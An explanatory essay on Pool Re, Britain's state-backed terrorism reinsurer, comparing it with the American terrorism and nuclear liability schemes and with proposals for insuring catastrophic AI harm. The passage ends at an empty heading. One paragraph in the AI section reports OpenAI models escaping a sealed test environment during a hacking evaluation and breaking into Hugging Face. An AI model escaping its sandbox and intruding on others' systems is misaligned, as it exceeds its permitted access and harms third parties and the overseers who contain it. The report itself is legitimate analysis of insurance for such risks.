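# Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, as a model for insuring AI catastrophe

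## Why did Britain create a state-backed terrorism reinsurer?

Pool Re (the Pool Reinsurance Company) is a British company that has covered insurers since 1993 against claims for terrorist damage to commercial property. The insurers own it, and the Treasury has promised to lend it whatever it needs if its own money runs out. Some people fear that AI could one day cause more harm than any private insurer could pay for, and they cite schemes like Pool Re as a way for insurers and a government to share the loss.

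### What makes a risk hard to insure

An insurer takes a small, certain payment (the premium) from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses worth £200,000 each, and each house has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. On average ten burn down, which costs the insurer £2 million. As long as the fires are independent of one another, the number is rarely far from ten. If the insurer charges each household £400, it collects £4 million, enough to cover twenty fires. More than twenty houses will burn down in only about one year in 600.

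Suppose the insurer instead covers 10,000 offices in one financial district, again worth £200,000 each (low for the City of London, but it keeps the sums the same), and once in a hundred years a bomb wrecks a tenth of them. Each office still has a one-in-1,000 chance of ruin in any year, and the average yearly loss is still £2 million. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes £200 million, which is fifty years of premiums. If the bomb goes off in year three, the insurer goes bankrupt and most of its customers get nothing. This is called correlated loss. One cause strikes many policyholders at once, so the insurer can't dilute the loss by spreading its cover across many policies, and selling more of them in the same district increases what it owes after a bomb.

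Insurers usually deal with this by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance, which covers part of the claims on policies they have sold. A reinsurer that covers bombs in London, storms in France and earthquakes in California can spread losses that would bankrupt a local firm. Reinsurance lets an insurer sell more cover and diversify its risks, as *Pool Reinsurance Company Limited* (2004), a ruling by the Office of Fair Trading, Britain's competition authority at the time, explains. It also helps insurers meet regulators' capital requirements, as Zager's *Terrorism Coverage and the United States Insurance Industry* (2005) notes.

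The example above assumes a price, but a reinsurer has to set one. Nobody in 1992 could say whether a large bomb would hit London once in a hundred years or once in ten, and the second answer makes the fair premium ten times as high. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from thousands of past cases, but they had almost no past city bombs to count, and bombers change their plans. Nobody knew how large the loss from a single bomb could be, either. In November 1992 the detonator of a huge IRA bomb under the Canary Wharf tower went off without setting off the main charge. If the main charge had exploded, insurers would have faced a far larger bill than for any earlier attack, according to a memorandum by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, *The Financial Consequences of the IRA Campaign in Britain* (1993).

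There is also moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A landlord with full cover has less reason to pay for guards, and an insurer that can pass on every claim has less reason to check for fraud. The standard remedy is to leave some of the loss with whoever can reduce it. In reinsurance, that share is called the retention, and the insurer must pay it before its reinsurance pays.

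### The first bomb

Until 1992, insurers in Great Britain included terrorism cover in commercial property policies at no extra charge. Businesses in Northern Ireland had been unable to buy such cover since about 1974, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1996), and the state compensated them instead.

On 10 April 1992, an IRA bomb exploded outside the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London. The Baltic Exchange's *In Remembrance* names the three people killed, the youngest of whom, Danielle Carter, was fifteen.

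Early estimates of the cost of the damage ran to £1.8 billion. In *The Bishopsgate Bomb*, Durman (1993) reported for the Independent that the figure was £750 million by December, when insurers were lobbying ministers, and ended at just over £300 million. Business Insurance's *UK's Pool Re to slash rates* (1998) put it at £350 million. According to the Irish memorandum, the figure fell because some buildings did not need demolishing after all and a recession had made builders and spare offices cheap.

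The error mattered because the bargaining took place before the high figure was corrected. British industry paid about £2 billion a year in premiums for protection against all other risks combined, according to *Terrorist attack brings fear of ruin to the City* (Durman, 1992). At £750 million, the loss from one van bomb equalled more than a third of those premiums. At the final figure it was nearer a sixth, which was still bad but less obviously beyond insurers' means.

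Reinsurers such as Munich Re bore most of the cost. The insurer Commercial Union, whose headquarters the blast destroyed, had an exposure of only £15 million. The reinsurers said they could not quantify the risk and refused to renew their terrorism cover after the end of December.

The bomb was one of several causes. In the Commons debate of 13 May 1993, Stuart Bell, speaking for the Labour opposition, listed the disasters that had already drained the reinsurance market: the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil rig, Hurricane Hugo, a refinery blast in Texas and the San Francisco earthquake (Hansard, 1993). Billion-dollar insured losses had occurred once every few years before 1987, but by 1993 they were occurring every year. Neil Hamilton, the junior trade minister in charge of the Bill, said that reinsurers short of capacity typically raise prices and drop their least attractive business. If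 so, part of the trouble in 1992 was an ordinary market swing, which helps explain why ministers expected private reinsurers to come back.

In November 1992, insurers announced that new and renewed policies on commercial and industrial property would include little or no terrorism cover from 1 January 1993.

### Why owners and lenders could not simply go without

A bank that lends against an office block takes the building as security, so it wants the building insured. The Office of Fair Trading found that loan and lease agreements often required comprehensive insurance. An owner who lost terrorism cover could therefore be in breach of a loan agreement even if no bomb went off.

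The British government acted before the deadline, so Britain never found out how much harm a loss of terrorism cover would have done. In the United States, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers refused to cover terrorism, lenders would not finance property without that cover, and developers abandoned large projects. Zager quotes President Bush's figure of more than $15 billion in property deals that fell through or stalled. The American shock was much larger than the British one, so the American case is better evidence of how a loss of cover harms the property market than of how much harm London would have suffered.

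British property owners feared for their own survival too. John Parry, chairman of the British Property Federation, warned that uninsured bomb damage could ruin even the biggest businesses. *Insurance Cover For Losses From Terrorism* (Parry, 1992), a Commons motion by the Labour MP Robert Parry that 24 MPs signed, predicted closures and job losses at department stores. Policies sold during 1992 still had months to run, so insurers would remain liable for new bombings after their own reinsurance had lapsed. John Parry wondered whether they would be solvent enough to pay.

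### The bargain of December 1992

The Association of British Insurers (ABI) first asked the government to copy the Northern Ireland scheme, under which taxpayers met the cost of damage above £220. Ministers had an obvious reason to refuse, because that scheme had cost £657 million in 24 years (Durman, 1992, *Government shares bomb insurance*) and the Baltic Exchange bomb alone seemed at the time to have cost more.

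Michael Heseltine, the trade secretary, wanted something closer to a commercial arrangement. He set out his proposal in a confidential minute to Major, now in the Northern Ireland public records (PRONI, *Insurance Against Terrorist Attacks*, 1992). Insurers would put all their terrorism premiums into a pool. If a year's claims exceeded the pool, the insurers would pay the excess up to 10 per cent of premiums, and the government would reinsure the rest. Including set-up and running costs, Heseltine put the insurers' worst case in the first year at around 20 per cent of premiums. Two of the terms addressed moral hazard. Insurers would bear enough of the loss to have a reason to "discipline claims", and owners of high-risk buildings would be called on to raise their security to the best current standard.

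Heseltine announced the deal in principle on 21 December, eleven days before most of the cover was due to end.

Hamilton gave the Commons several reasons the following May for offering a guarantee instead of having the state insure the buildings itself or compensate victims out of taxes. Insurers already knew how to settle claims, and he thought a compensation scheme would be slower. Premiums would put the cost on the owners who benefited, so taxpayers should pay nothing over the life of the scheme. He argued that the burden on owners was light, typically £8,000 a year for a £10 million city-centre block, or less than two days' rent.

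Pool Re would pay the government for its backing. Hamilton argued that if the government charged nothing, the arrangement would be permanent, because no commercial reinsurer could ever compete with free cover. Charging a fee would allow private firms to return and the government to withdraw.

Hamilton expected the scheme to cost taxpayers nothing, but in the same speech he promised to back the insurers for as long as necessary, without being deflected by "considerations of cost", and it was this promise that kept them in the market.

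### The second bomb, and the Act

On Saturday 24 April 1993 the IRA bombed Bishopsgate, a few streets from the Baltic Exchange, killing one person, injuring dozens and damaging the NatWest Tower. Pool Re had existed as a company since March, but Parliament had not yet passed the law behind it, so the arrangement depended on ministers' promises. Three days later Major told the Commons that cover had been in force since 1 January and that the government would honour it (Hansard, 1993).

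Parliament then passed the legislation in three weeks. Heseltine presented the Bill on 6 May, the Commons debated it on 13 May, and the Lords took it through every stage on 27 May, when it became the Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993. The Act authorises ministers to pay what they owe under a reinsurance agreement for terrorist damage in Great Britain, including damage that occurred before the agreement existed. Ministers signed that agreement with Pool Re on 30 July.

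The pool looked short of money. The press had expected it to raise about £400 million a year, and Heseltine's private target was £500 million, but many firms outside London decided they could do without terrorism cover. Two days after the Bishopsgate bombing, Durman predicted that it alone would exhaust the pool and cost the government £200 million or more.

According to Pool Re's first annual report, as covered in Durman (1994), *Pool Re shows pounds 140m City bomb shortfall*, the insured cost of the bomb was about £700 million, roughly double the ABI's first estimate. The ABI had made the opposite error with the Baltic Exchange, where its estimate was more than double the true cost. Only £360 million of the £700 million fell on Pool Re, partly because some insurers still had older reinsurance contracts in force. Premiums for the year came to £222 million, which left Pool Re short by nearly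 £140 million. It did not call on the government, because it had paid only £47.6 million of claims by the end of 1993 and could put later premiums and investment income towards the rest.

Pool Re survived its first test as much because it had time to collect more premiums as because of the money it already held. A private insurer whose claims exceeded its funds by that much would have struggled to stay in business long enough to collect the next year's premiums. Pool Re could wait for them because everyone knew the government would pay if its funds ran out.

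### What the critics said

Every party supported the Bill, but some speakers had objections. David Trimble, an Ulster Unionist MP, preferred the Northern Ireland scheme because it covered everyone. He argued that keeping public order is the state's job, so the state should pay when it fails, whether or not the victim was insured. The Labour MP Bernie Grant described the case of two minicab drivers from his constituency, whom gunmen had forced to carry bombs across London on the night of the Bishopsgate bomb. Both men abandoned their cars and raised the alarm, but the bombs destroyed the cars. Neither could claim, because they had bought only the cheaper third-party insurance, which pays for harm to others. Hamilton praised the drivers but maintained that the Bill offered reinsurance, not compensation.

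Trimble also asked whether insurers would try to detect fraud when they could pass the cost to the government. Heseltine's 10 per cent slice was meant to address this, but under the December terms insurers paid nothing towards a year's claims beyond 110 per cent of premiums. Trimble's concern therefore applied most to the largest attacks, where the public had most to lose.

Others focused on the cost to taxpayers. Tim Smith, a Conservative who backed the scheme, called it "a bit of a blank cheque", and according to the Bill's financial memorandum, nobody could estimate the scheme's cost. The Independent's *View from City Road* (1993) complained that insurers had won a "cracking deal" because of a wrong number. The column put the cost of the Bishopsgate bombing at £5 million to £10 million for each leading firm, about as much as a big industrial fire. It still supported the idea but called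 for higher premiums. The government soon insisted on sharp increases.

Higher premiums intensified the dispute over who should pay them. The Corporation of London, which owned £5 billion of property in the capital, said that the scheme would double its premiums. It wanted the whole country to share the cost because the fight against terrorism was a national one. John Greenway, a Conservative MP with twenty years in insurance, worried that if only the owners who felt exposed bought cover, the pool would hold mostly the buildings most likely to be hit. The low take-up outside the big cities suggests that his concern was justified.

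The pool appeared to be spent, so the British Treasury would have to pay directly for damage from any further bomb that year. In a second version of the Department of Foreign Affairs memorandum, Irish diplomats worried that the IRA would see this as an incentive to attack. British ministers thought the scheme would discourage attacks, because businesses that could rebuild quickly would deny the bombers their aim, but neither side had much evidence.

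Bell asked whether a pool of competing insurers, all selling through one mechanism, might break European competition law. Ministers expected no serious trouble. Eleven years later the Office of Fair Trading ruled that three of Pool Re's rules restricted competition appreciably, but exempted them.

The government wrongly expected the arrangements to be temporary. Hamilton had said that the state would withdraw once commercial reinsurers returned. Some began to return in the late 1990s, but they withdrew again after 11 September 2001, and some insurers in the Lloyd's market that had stayed outside Pool Re joined it.

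## How does Pool Re work, and who pays after an attack?

A company that owns a £10 million office block in Manchester, for example, buys a commercial property policy and pays extra for terrorism cover. Its insurer covers the first part of any terrorism loss and reinsures the rest with Pool Re. Pool Re spends some of its income on its own reinsurance and pays a larger share to the Treasury for its guarantee. After an attack, the company claims from its insurer, the insurer claims from Pool Re, and Pool Re draws on its savings, its reinsurers and, as a last resort, the Treasury.

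### Who belongs, and what they pay

Pool Re has 114 members, made up of 91 companies and 23 syndicates from the Lloyd's market, according to its annual report for 2025–26 (Pool Re, 2026). Some are captives, insurers that a large business sets up to insure itself. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal watchdog, estimated in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2022) that around 95 per cent of the market for terrorism insurance on commercial property goes through Pool Re.

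Pool Re must accept every risk that meets the scheme's criteria, without limit, provided the property is in England, Scotland or Wales. A member can therefore offer terrorism cover to any client who asks, up to the full value of the policy. An ordinary reinsurer can turn down a building it thinks too risky, and no private company could safely promise to accept risks without limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, sets Pool Re's capital requirement at zero because it counts the Treasury's guarantee among Pool Re's resources.

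In 2025–26 members paid Pool Re £263.7 million to reinsure £1.9 trillion of property and £0.4 trillion of business interruption, the income that firms lose while they cannot trade. That averages about £1,150 a year for £10 million of cover, though prices vary with location. The old tariff divided the country into four zones, according to HM Treasury (2022). Pool Re now uses a model with much finer geographical data, along with estimates of how often each type of attack might happen and where terrorists have the intent and ability to strike. An independent firm reviewed the model's assumptions, but there is no long record of attacks to check them against.

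The Treasury receives half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of its annual surplus. In 2025–26 these came to £131.9 million and £101.2 million, a total of £233.1 million. Private reinsurance cost another £59 million. Pool Re therefore spent more on its own protection than it collected from members, and it lost £49 million on its insurance business even though it had no claims to pay. The fund now grows because of its investments, which earned £493 million that year. A new scheme would not have these investments.

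Members also receive a dividend, set at the same quarter of the surplus that the Treasury gets. They shared £86.4 million in September 2025.

### The 2022 review and the new treaty

The Treasury reviews the scheme every five years, according to Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024). The review that ended in March 2022 kept the unlimited guarantee but changed much else about the scheme. Official statisticians had already classified Pool Re as part of central government in 2020. After the review it became an arm's-length body of the Treasury, so it runs its own operations but follows public rules on spending and audit. Insurance Edge's *Pool Re Welcomes UK Gov Review* (2022) reported that members voted to accept the terms, under which the fund remained Pool Re's property.

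In return for the guarantee, Pool Re agreed to look for ways to pass risk back to private firms. The largest reform took effect on 1 April 2025. Insurers used to pass on their terrorism risks policy by policy, but each member now buys a single contract a year for its whole portfolio. Pool Re pays once the member's total terrorism losses for the year exceed the member's retention. The industry calls this an annual aggregate excess of loss treaty.

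Suppose an insurer has a retention of £20 million and suffers two terrorism losses in the same year, each of £15 million. It pays all of the first loss and £5 million of the second. Pool Re pays the remaining £10 million, and it would pay any third loss that year in full.

Members choose their own retentions, subject to an industry-wide minimum. They can choose one level for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks and another for everything else, so an insurer can keep more of the risk from bombs than from anthrax. Total retentions rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million in April 2025 and £536 million a year later.

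Tom Clementi, Pool Re's chief executive, calls this a significant transfer of risk to the private sector. The change nearly doubled the amount insurers could lose, which should reduce moral hazard. But the extra £261 million is only about 2 per cent of the money available to cover a large attack before taxpayers have to pay.

### Who decides that an attack was terrorism

Pool Re pays only after the Treasury certifies that an event was an act of terrorism. Under the scheme's definition, the attacker must have a connection with an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government. In new guidance published during 2025–26, the Treasury confirmed that one person can commit an act of terrorism and that a hoax may count even if it damages nothing. The connection with an organisation is still necessary, so an attacker with a private grievance and no such connection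 would seem to fall outside the scheme, however great the damage.

In the most recent case, on 23 March 2026, arsonists set fire to three ambulances at the Machzike Hadath Synagogue in Golders Green, north London, and damaged the building. The Treasury certified the attack on 14 April. The loss was well within the insurer's retention, so Pool Re paid nothing, but the claim used up part of that retention for the year.

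If the Treasury refuses to certify an event, the insurer cannot recover its loss from Pool Re. The policyholder might still have a claim, since ordinary property policies cover fires and explosions with other causes. The insurer would then have to pay it with whatever ordinary reinsurance it had. Jonathan Gray, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, warns that if the Treasury does certify an attack, a business without terrorism cover gets no payment for the damage.

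The Treasury thus decides a question in which it has a financial interest, because it would have to lend money after a large enough attack. The hardest cases may be attacks sponsored by a foreign state, because Pool Re's cover excludes war. In May 2024 the company sent the Treasury scenarios involving foreign states. The guidance that followed did not change the cover, and Pool Re's board still treats uncertainty about the definition as a strategic risk.

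### The layers of payment

As of 31 March 2026, Pool Re and its members could cover £13.1 billion of losses before needing a Treasury loan.

Member insurers pay the first £450 million of their losses, which is their combined retention. Pool Re's fund then pays until members' losses reach £700 million. Between £700 million and £1 billion, a catastrophe bond pays a third of the losses and the fund pays the rest. Investors put up £100 million for the bond for three years. If terrorism losses stay below £700 million, they get it back with interest, at 5.9 percentage points a year above the going rate. If losses reach £1 billion, they lose the full £100 million.

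Pool Re buys reinsurance for itself, called retrocession, which covers £2.75 billion of losses above £1 billion. It placed the current three-year contract with 65 international reinsurers in March 2026. Gallin (2026) reported in *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement* that the contract covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Pool Re pays £46.4 million for the first year, or about 1.7 per cent of the sum covered. At that price, about 59 years of premiums would pay for one total loss.

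In 1992 reinsurers said that they could not quantify terrorism risk. They now compete to cover part of it, and Pool Re obtained a 14 per cent price cut after adjusting for risk. Reinsurers pay only after members and Pool Re have met the first £1 billion of losses, and the amount they can lose is capped. Their return shows that private firms will take a fixed amount of terrorism risk at a reasonable price, but not that they would take the unlimited part.

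When the retrocession runs out, the rest of Pool Re's fund pays. The fund stood at £7.4 billion in March 2026 and £7.3 billion a year earlier, which is the figure Clementi gives in City AM's *Pool Re*. The next £2.37 billion comes from premiums that Pool Re has paid the Treasury since 2001, which the Treasury credits to Pool Re if there is a claim. Pool Re turns to the backstop, the Treasury's commitment to lend without limit, only after that money is spent.

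The table shows how these layers would split the cost of two hypothetical attacks, one causing £2 billion of insured damage and the other £20 billion. Each example assumes that the attack is conventional, is the only one that year, and uses up every member's retention. A real bomb would hit only some insurers' clients, so members would pay less than the table shows and Pool Re's fund would pay more.

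| Who pays (£ billion) | Money available | £2bn attack | £20bn attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pool Re's fund, up to £1bn of losses | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Catastrophe bond | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Retrocession | 2.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | 6.99 | 0 | 6.99 |
| Premiums already paid to the Treasury | 2.37 | 0 | 2.37 |
| New loan from the Treasury | No limit | 0 | 6.89 |
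| Total | | 2.00 | 20.00 |

The £2 billion attack would cost nearly three times as much as the 1993 Bishopsgate bomb, before adjusting for inflation. International reinsurers would pay half, and the fund would lose only about 6 per cent of its value. The £20 billion attack would empty the fund and leave Pool Re owing the Treasury almost £7 billion.

Pool Re would not need all of this money at once, because its claims have taken 26 months to settle on average. It also keeps about 64 per cent of its investments in bonds that it expects it could sell within days. The more serious danger is that the attack coincides with a financial crisis, which would shrink the fund just as the claims arrived. Pool Re lists this among its emerging risks.

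The £13.1 billion figure also overstates taxpayers' protection, because it includes £2.37 billion that the Treasury already holds. Unless the Treasury has kept that money separate from its general funds, it would have to raise the cash when Pool Re asked for it, so an attack would start to strain the public finances at about £10.7 billion. The OBR put the equivalent total at £11 billion in March 2022, including £1.4 billion of past premiums. Growth in this credit with the Treasury accounts for nearly half of the increase since then.

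### Is the guarantee a loan?

The Treasury's commitment to Pool Re is a loan, but the Treasury might not get all of it back. HM Treasury's *HMT launches review of Pool Reinsurance Limited* describes the commitment as an unlimited loan. According to the notes to Pool Re's accounts, Pool Re must repay the money in certain circumstances, subject to agreement between the two sides. If the agreement itself ends, the Treasury has no right to repayment in some cases. The accounts give no timetable for repayment.

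The Treasury holds a floating charge over Pool Re's assets as security. It can enforce this lender's claim if Pool Re defaults on certain obligations or the agreement ends. After a £20 billion attack, though, the Treasury would have little left to claim except future premiums.

At the present £264 million a year, those premiums would take 26 years to repay a debt of £6.89 billion, even with no interest, running costs or further attacks. This assumes all of Pool Re's income goes towards repayment, which is possible because Pool Re stops owing the Treasury its usual fee when its funds fall to £1 billion or less. By comparison, the shortfall after Bishopsgate was smaller than a single year's premiums.

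Pool Re would presumably raise its prices, as it did after 1993. But businesses can drop terrorism cover, and Pool Re acknowledges in its accounts that it continues only as long as its members want it to. If the debt were large enough, members might leave instead of paying it off. Taxpayers could then bear the loss on the government's loan.

### What Pool Re has paid so far

According to its 2026 annual report, Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified events since 1993 and has never called on the guarantee. The OBR reports more than £1.25 billion for 17 attacks. Inflation explains the difference in the amounts. Pool Re's website gives the same £1.25 billion as an inflation-adjusted figure, but the same page also puts the adjusted total at £1.68 billion.

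Neither Pool Re nor the OBR explains why one count is 13 and the other 17. The list of 17 may include attacks for which members' retentions covered the whole cost, as at Golders Green, but that is a guess. The £634 million figure for 13 events is better because it is the most recent and counts only certified events.

Most of that money probably went on the Bishopsgate bomb. Pool Re's share is estimated at £360 million, which would be 57 per cent of everything it has paid in 33 years. Its latest accounts show only one claim in the nine years before 2025–26, for £787,000 in 2017. According to City AM, the last payment was for that year's Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people.

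Pool Re's record shows that it can handle bombs of the size the IRA used, and that a fund can grow very large over three decades with few claims. Its supporters often cite the unused guarantee as proof that the scheme protects taxpayers, but no attack on British property in that period cost close to £1 billion, and the upper layers have never had to pay out.

### Wider cover, and the firms that go without

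At first, Pool Re covered only fire and explosion, because it was designed for large vehicle bombs. It has since widened its cover three times, according to Pool Re's *Our comprehensive cover*. In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, it added chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, at limits no lower than those for bombs. In 2018 it added physical damage that terrorists cause by remote digital means, such as hacking a machine to make it overheat. This cover excludes data and revenue lost in a cyber attack unless there is physical damage.

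The third addition followed the London Bridge attack of 2017, when many firms turned out to have no cover for income they lost while their own premises were undamaged, as can happen to a restaurant behind a police cordon. The 1993 Act applied only to damage, so Parliament had to change the law before Pool Re could offer this cover in 2019. Pool Re has now cut the price by 60 per cent to encourage insurers to take it up, which suggests that few wanted it.

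In each case except the cyber extension, the scheme changed after the threat did, with a gap of one or two years after the 2001 and 2017 attacks. For the cyber extension, Pool Re and the Treasury acted on research by a Cambridge risk centre before any such attack had produced a claim.

Around 95 per cent of small and medium-sized firms have no terrorism cover, according to Pool Re's 2025 market consultation. Pool Re can still have a 95 per cent share of the market because that share counts only the insurance people buy. Terrorism cover has been an optional extra since 1993, and many owners of small firms don't realise their policy leaves it out.

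In April 2026 Pool Re began offering insurers a discount on their reinsurance if they put terrorism cover back into standard policies for small firms, at little or no extra cost to the customer. This should work better than advertising, because owners would get the cover without having to think about terrorism. It would also spread premiums over more low-risk buildings, which would ease John Greenway's worry in 1993 that only the most exposed owners would pay in. But insurers need six to nine months to change their systems after they decide to take part, and none had yet committed when Gray discussed the scheme in the 2026 annual report.

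Until that changes, the layers protect fewer businesses than their size suggests. After a bomb in a town centre, Pool Re could still have billions in its fund while most of the small shops nearby were unable to claim. Their owners would probably turn to the government for help.

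## Which AI insurance proposals draw on these precedents?

British insurers dropped terrorism cover in 1992 after a bomb had cost their reinsurers hundreds of millions of pounds, but American insurers are starting to drop AI cover before any disaster. In 2026 more than 60 of them asked state regulators to let them exclude harm involving AI from business policies. Regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

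Most existing policies still cover AI because they don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have mostly charged nothing for it. Some want only the option to end it. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion is much broader and would apply even where the use of AI is only "alleged", so a business could lose its cover because someone suing it had mentioned AI in the complaint.

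After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers also asked state regulators to let them exclude terrorism, and most regulators had agreed by early 2002 (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*).

A few specialists sell AI cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. The broker Aon reportedly arranged about $300 million for OpenAI. CSIS compares these sums with the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

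Insurers also fear correlated losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A fault in one model could therefore harm thousands of businesses at once, much as one bomb can damage a whole district.

An incident in July 2026 showed how unclear insurance cover for AI incidents is. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. A victim's own insurance might not pay either, because some cyber policies may define a "user" as an employee or contractor, which would exclude a rogue AI.

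Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, think such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber attacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims, though the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. A market in $50 million policies would still cover very little of a disaster costing tens of billions.

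### How the American terrorism programme shares losses

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers and commits the US Treasury to share the largest losses. The Treasury secretary can certify an attack only if it causes at least $5 million of insured losses. The government pays only if certified losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year.

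Each insurer first pays a retention, which the Act calls a deductible, equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the programme covers. The government then pays 80 per cent of the insurer's remaining losses. The programme stops at $100 billion of losses a year. Beyond that, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its retention owes anything, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the excess losses.

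Suppose an insurer collected $500 million in the relevant premiums last year and now faces $300 million in claims from an attack. The insurer pays the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $200 million, or $140 million in all, and the government pays the other $160 million.

The US government charges no fee in advance, whereas Pool Re pays the British Treasury for its guarantee every year. Instead, the US Treasury must recover 140 per cent of its spending after an attack through a surcharge on commercial insurance, though recovery becomes optional once insurers' own share of the losses passes a threshold in the tens of billions of dollars. In this example, the Treasury would collect $224 million, partly from businesses that never bought terrorism cover.

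Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy, which is fair in that insurers get a valuable guarantee for free. But after a moderate attack, policyholders would repay more than the government had spent, so taxpayers are mainly exposed to very large attacks.

The programme has never paid a claim, and it expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives passed an extension to 2034 in June 2026. The Senate passed its own version on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The renewal was still not law on 7 December, when *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (Newsroom America, 2026) listed a terrorism insurance bill for a House vote the next day.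 That bill has the same title as the Senate's, which suggests the House was preparing to accept the Senate's version.

### How the nuclear industry shares losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 concerns third-party liability cover for harm that a nuclear accident does to other people, whereas Pool Re mainly supports first-party cover, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own building.

Private insurers provide the first layer, of about $500 million, through a nuclear insurance pool. Each insurer decides how much it can afford to lose, which sets its share of every policy's premiums and claims. An insurer with a 2 per cent share would pay $10 million of a $500 million loss. Members normally keep their shares instead of reinsuring them, so that they don't pick up more of the same risk by reinsuring one another. Pools in different countries also reinsure each other, which spreads the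 cost of an American accident to insurers abroad.

The nuclear industry provides the second layer, of about $13 billion. Operators pay nothing towards it until an accident exhausts the first layer, and then every operator owes a share for each of its reactors. With roughly 100 reactors in the country, a $10 billion accident would cost the insurers $500 million and the operators about $95 million per reactor. This gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. But the second layer depends on operators being able to pay after an accident that might have hurt the whole industry.

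Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, which overstates its legal commitment. The Act limits the industry's liability to roughly the first two layers. Above them, it commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it judges necessary to compensate the public in full, but it gives victims no automatic right to federal money. A $30 billion accident would leave about $16.5 billion to that later decision.

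The state's role was larger at first. In 1957 private insurers could provide only $60 million, so the government promised another $500 million and charged each operator a fee. Congress replaced that promise with the industry's shared layer from 1975 onwards, as the number of reactors grew. The British government had hoped to withdraw from terrorism insurance in a similar way, but it has not done so.

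| Scheme | Who is insured | Who pays in advance | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool Re | Owners of commercial property in Great Britain, through their insurers | Insurers pay Pool Re, which pays the Treasury | A loan without limit, once Pool Re's own money runs out |
| TRIA | American businesses, through their insurers | Customers pay insurers, but nobody pays the government | 80 per cent of losses above each insurer's retention, within a $100 billion yearly cap |
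| Price-Anderson | Nuclear operators, for harm to others | Operators pay for the first layer only | No fixed sum, only a promise that Congress will act |

### A government insurer that charges for danger

The AI insurance proposals discussed here draw little on Pool Re. CSIS mentions it as history, and the others draw mainly on American schemes.

The most radical design starts from the fact that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, is worth $500 billion, and one of its models causes $5 trillion of damage. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. No court can make it pay the other $4.5 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

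*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them before any harm occurs. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Trout thinks a private insurer would only hinder the government, which wants to influence developers' behaviour itself.

A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate how likely they are. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from one training run at one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100 million, and a fully risk-based fee would be about that much. By contrast, the old federal fee for nuclear operators depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

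The survey has to include the developers, because they know most about their own models, but they would save money by understating the danger. Trout's answer is a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In the standard version, part of the score for an answer is

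log (share who gave the answer ÷ share whom respondents predicted would give it).

If 30 per cent of the experts choose "above 1 per cent" when the typical prediction was that 10 per cent would, that answer scores log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that 10 per cent choose when the typical prediction was 30 per cent loses the same amount. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. Answering honestly therefore gives an expert the highest expected score, provided that enough of the other experts are honest too.

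To discourage developers from understating the risks, Trout would choose mostly independent experts as respondents and could ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Developers could still collude, so he would fine those that did and reward whistleblowers.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing, which gives more to projects with many backers. To find a project's total funding, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the sum. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no public money, but one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets $12 million from the government, for a total of $16 million. The formula helps because each developer would otherwise prefer to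 let its rivals pay for research that benefits them all.

Trout accepts that both methods need more testing and that a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous projects, and the programme would not really be insurance. He uses the American terrorism and nuclear schemes as precedents but doesn't name Pool Re.

### Layers of private and public cover

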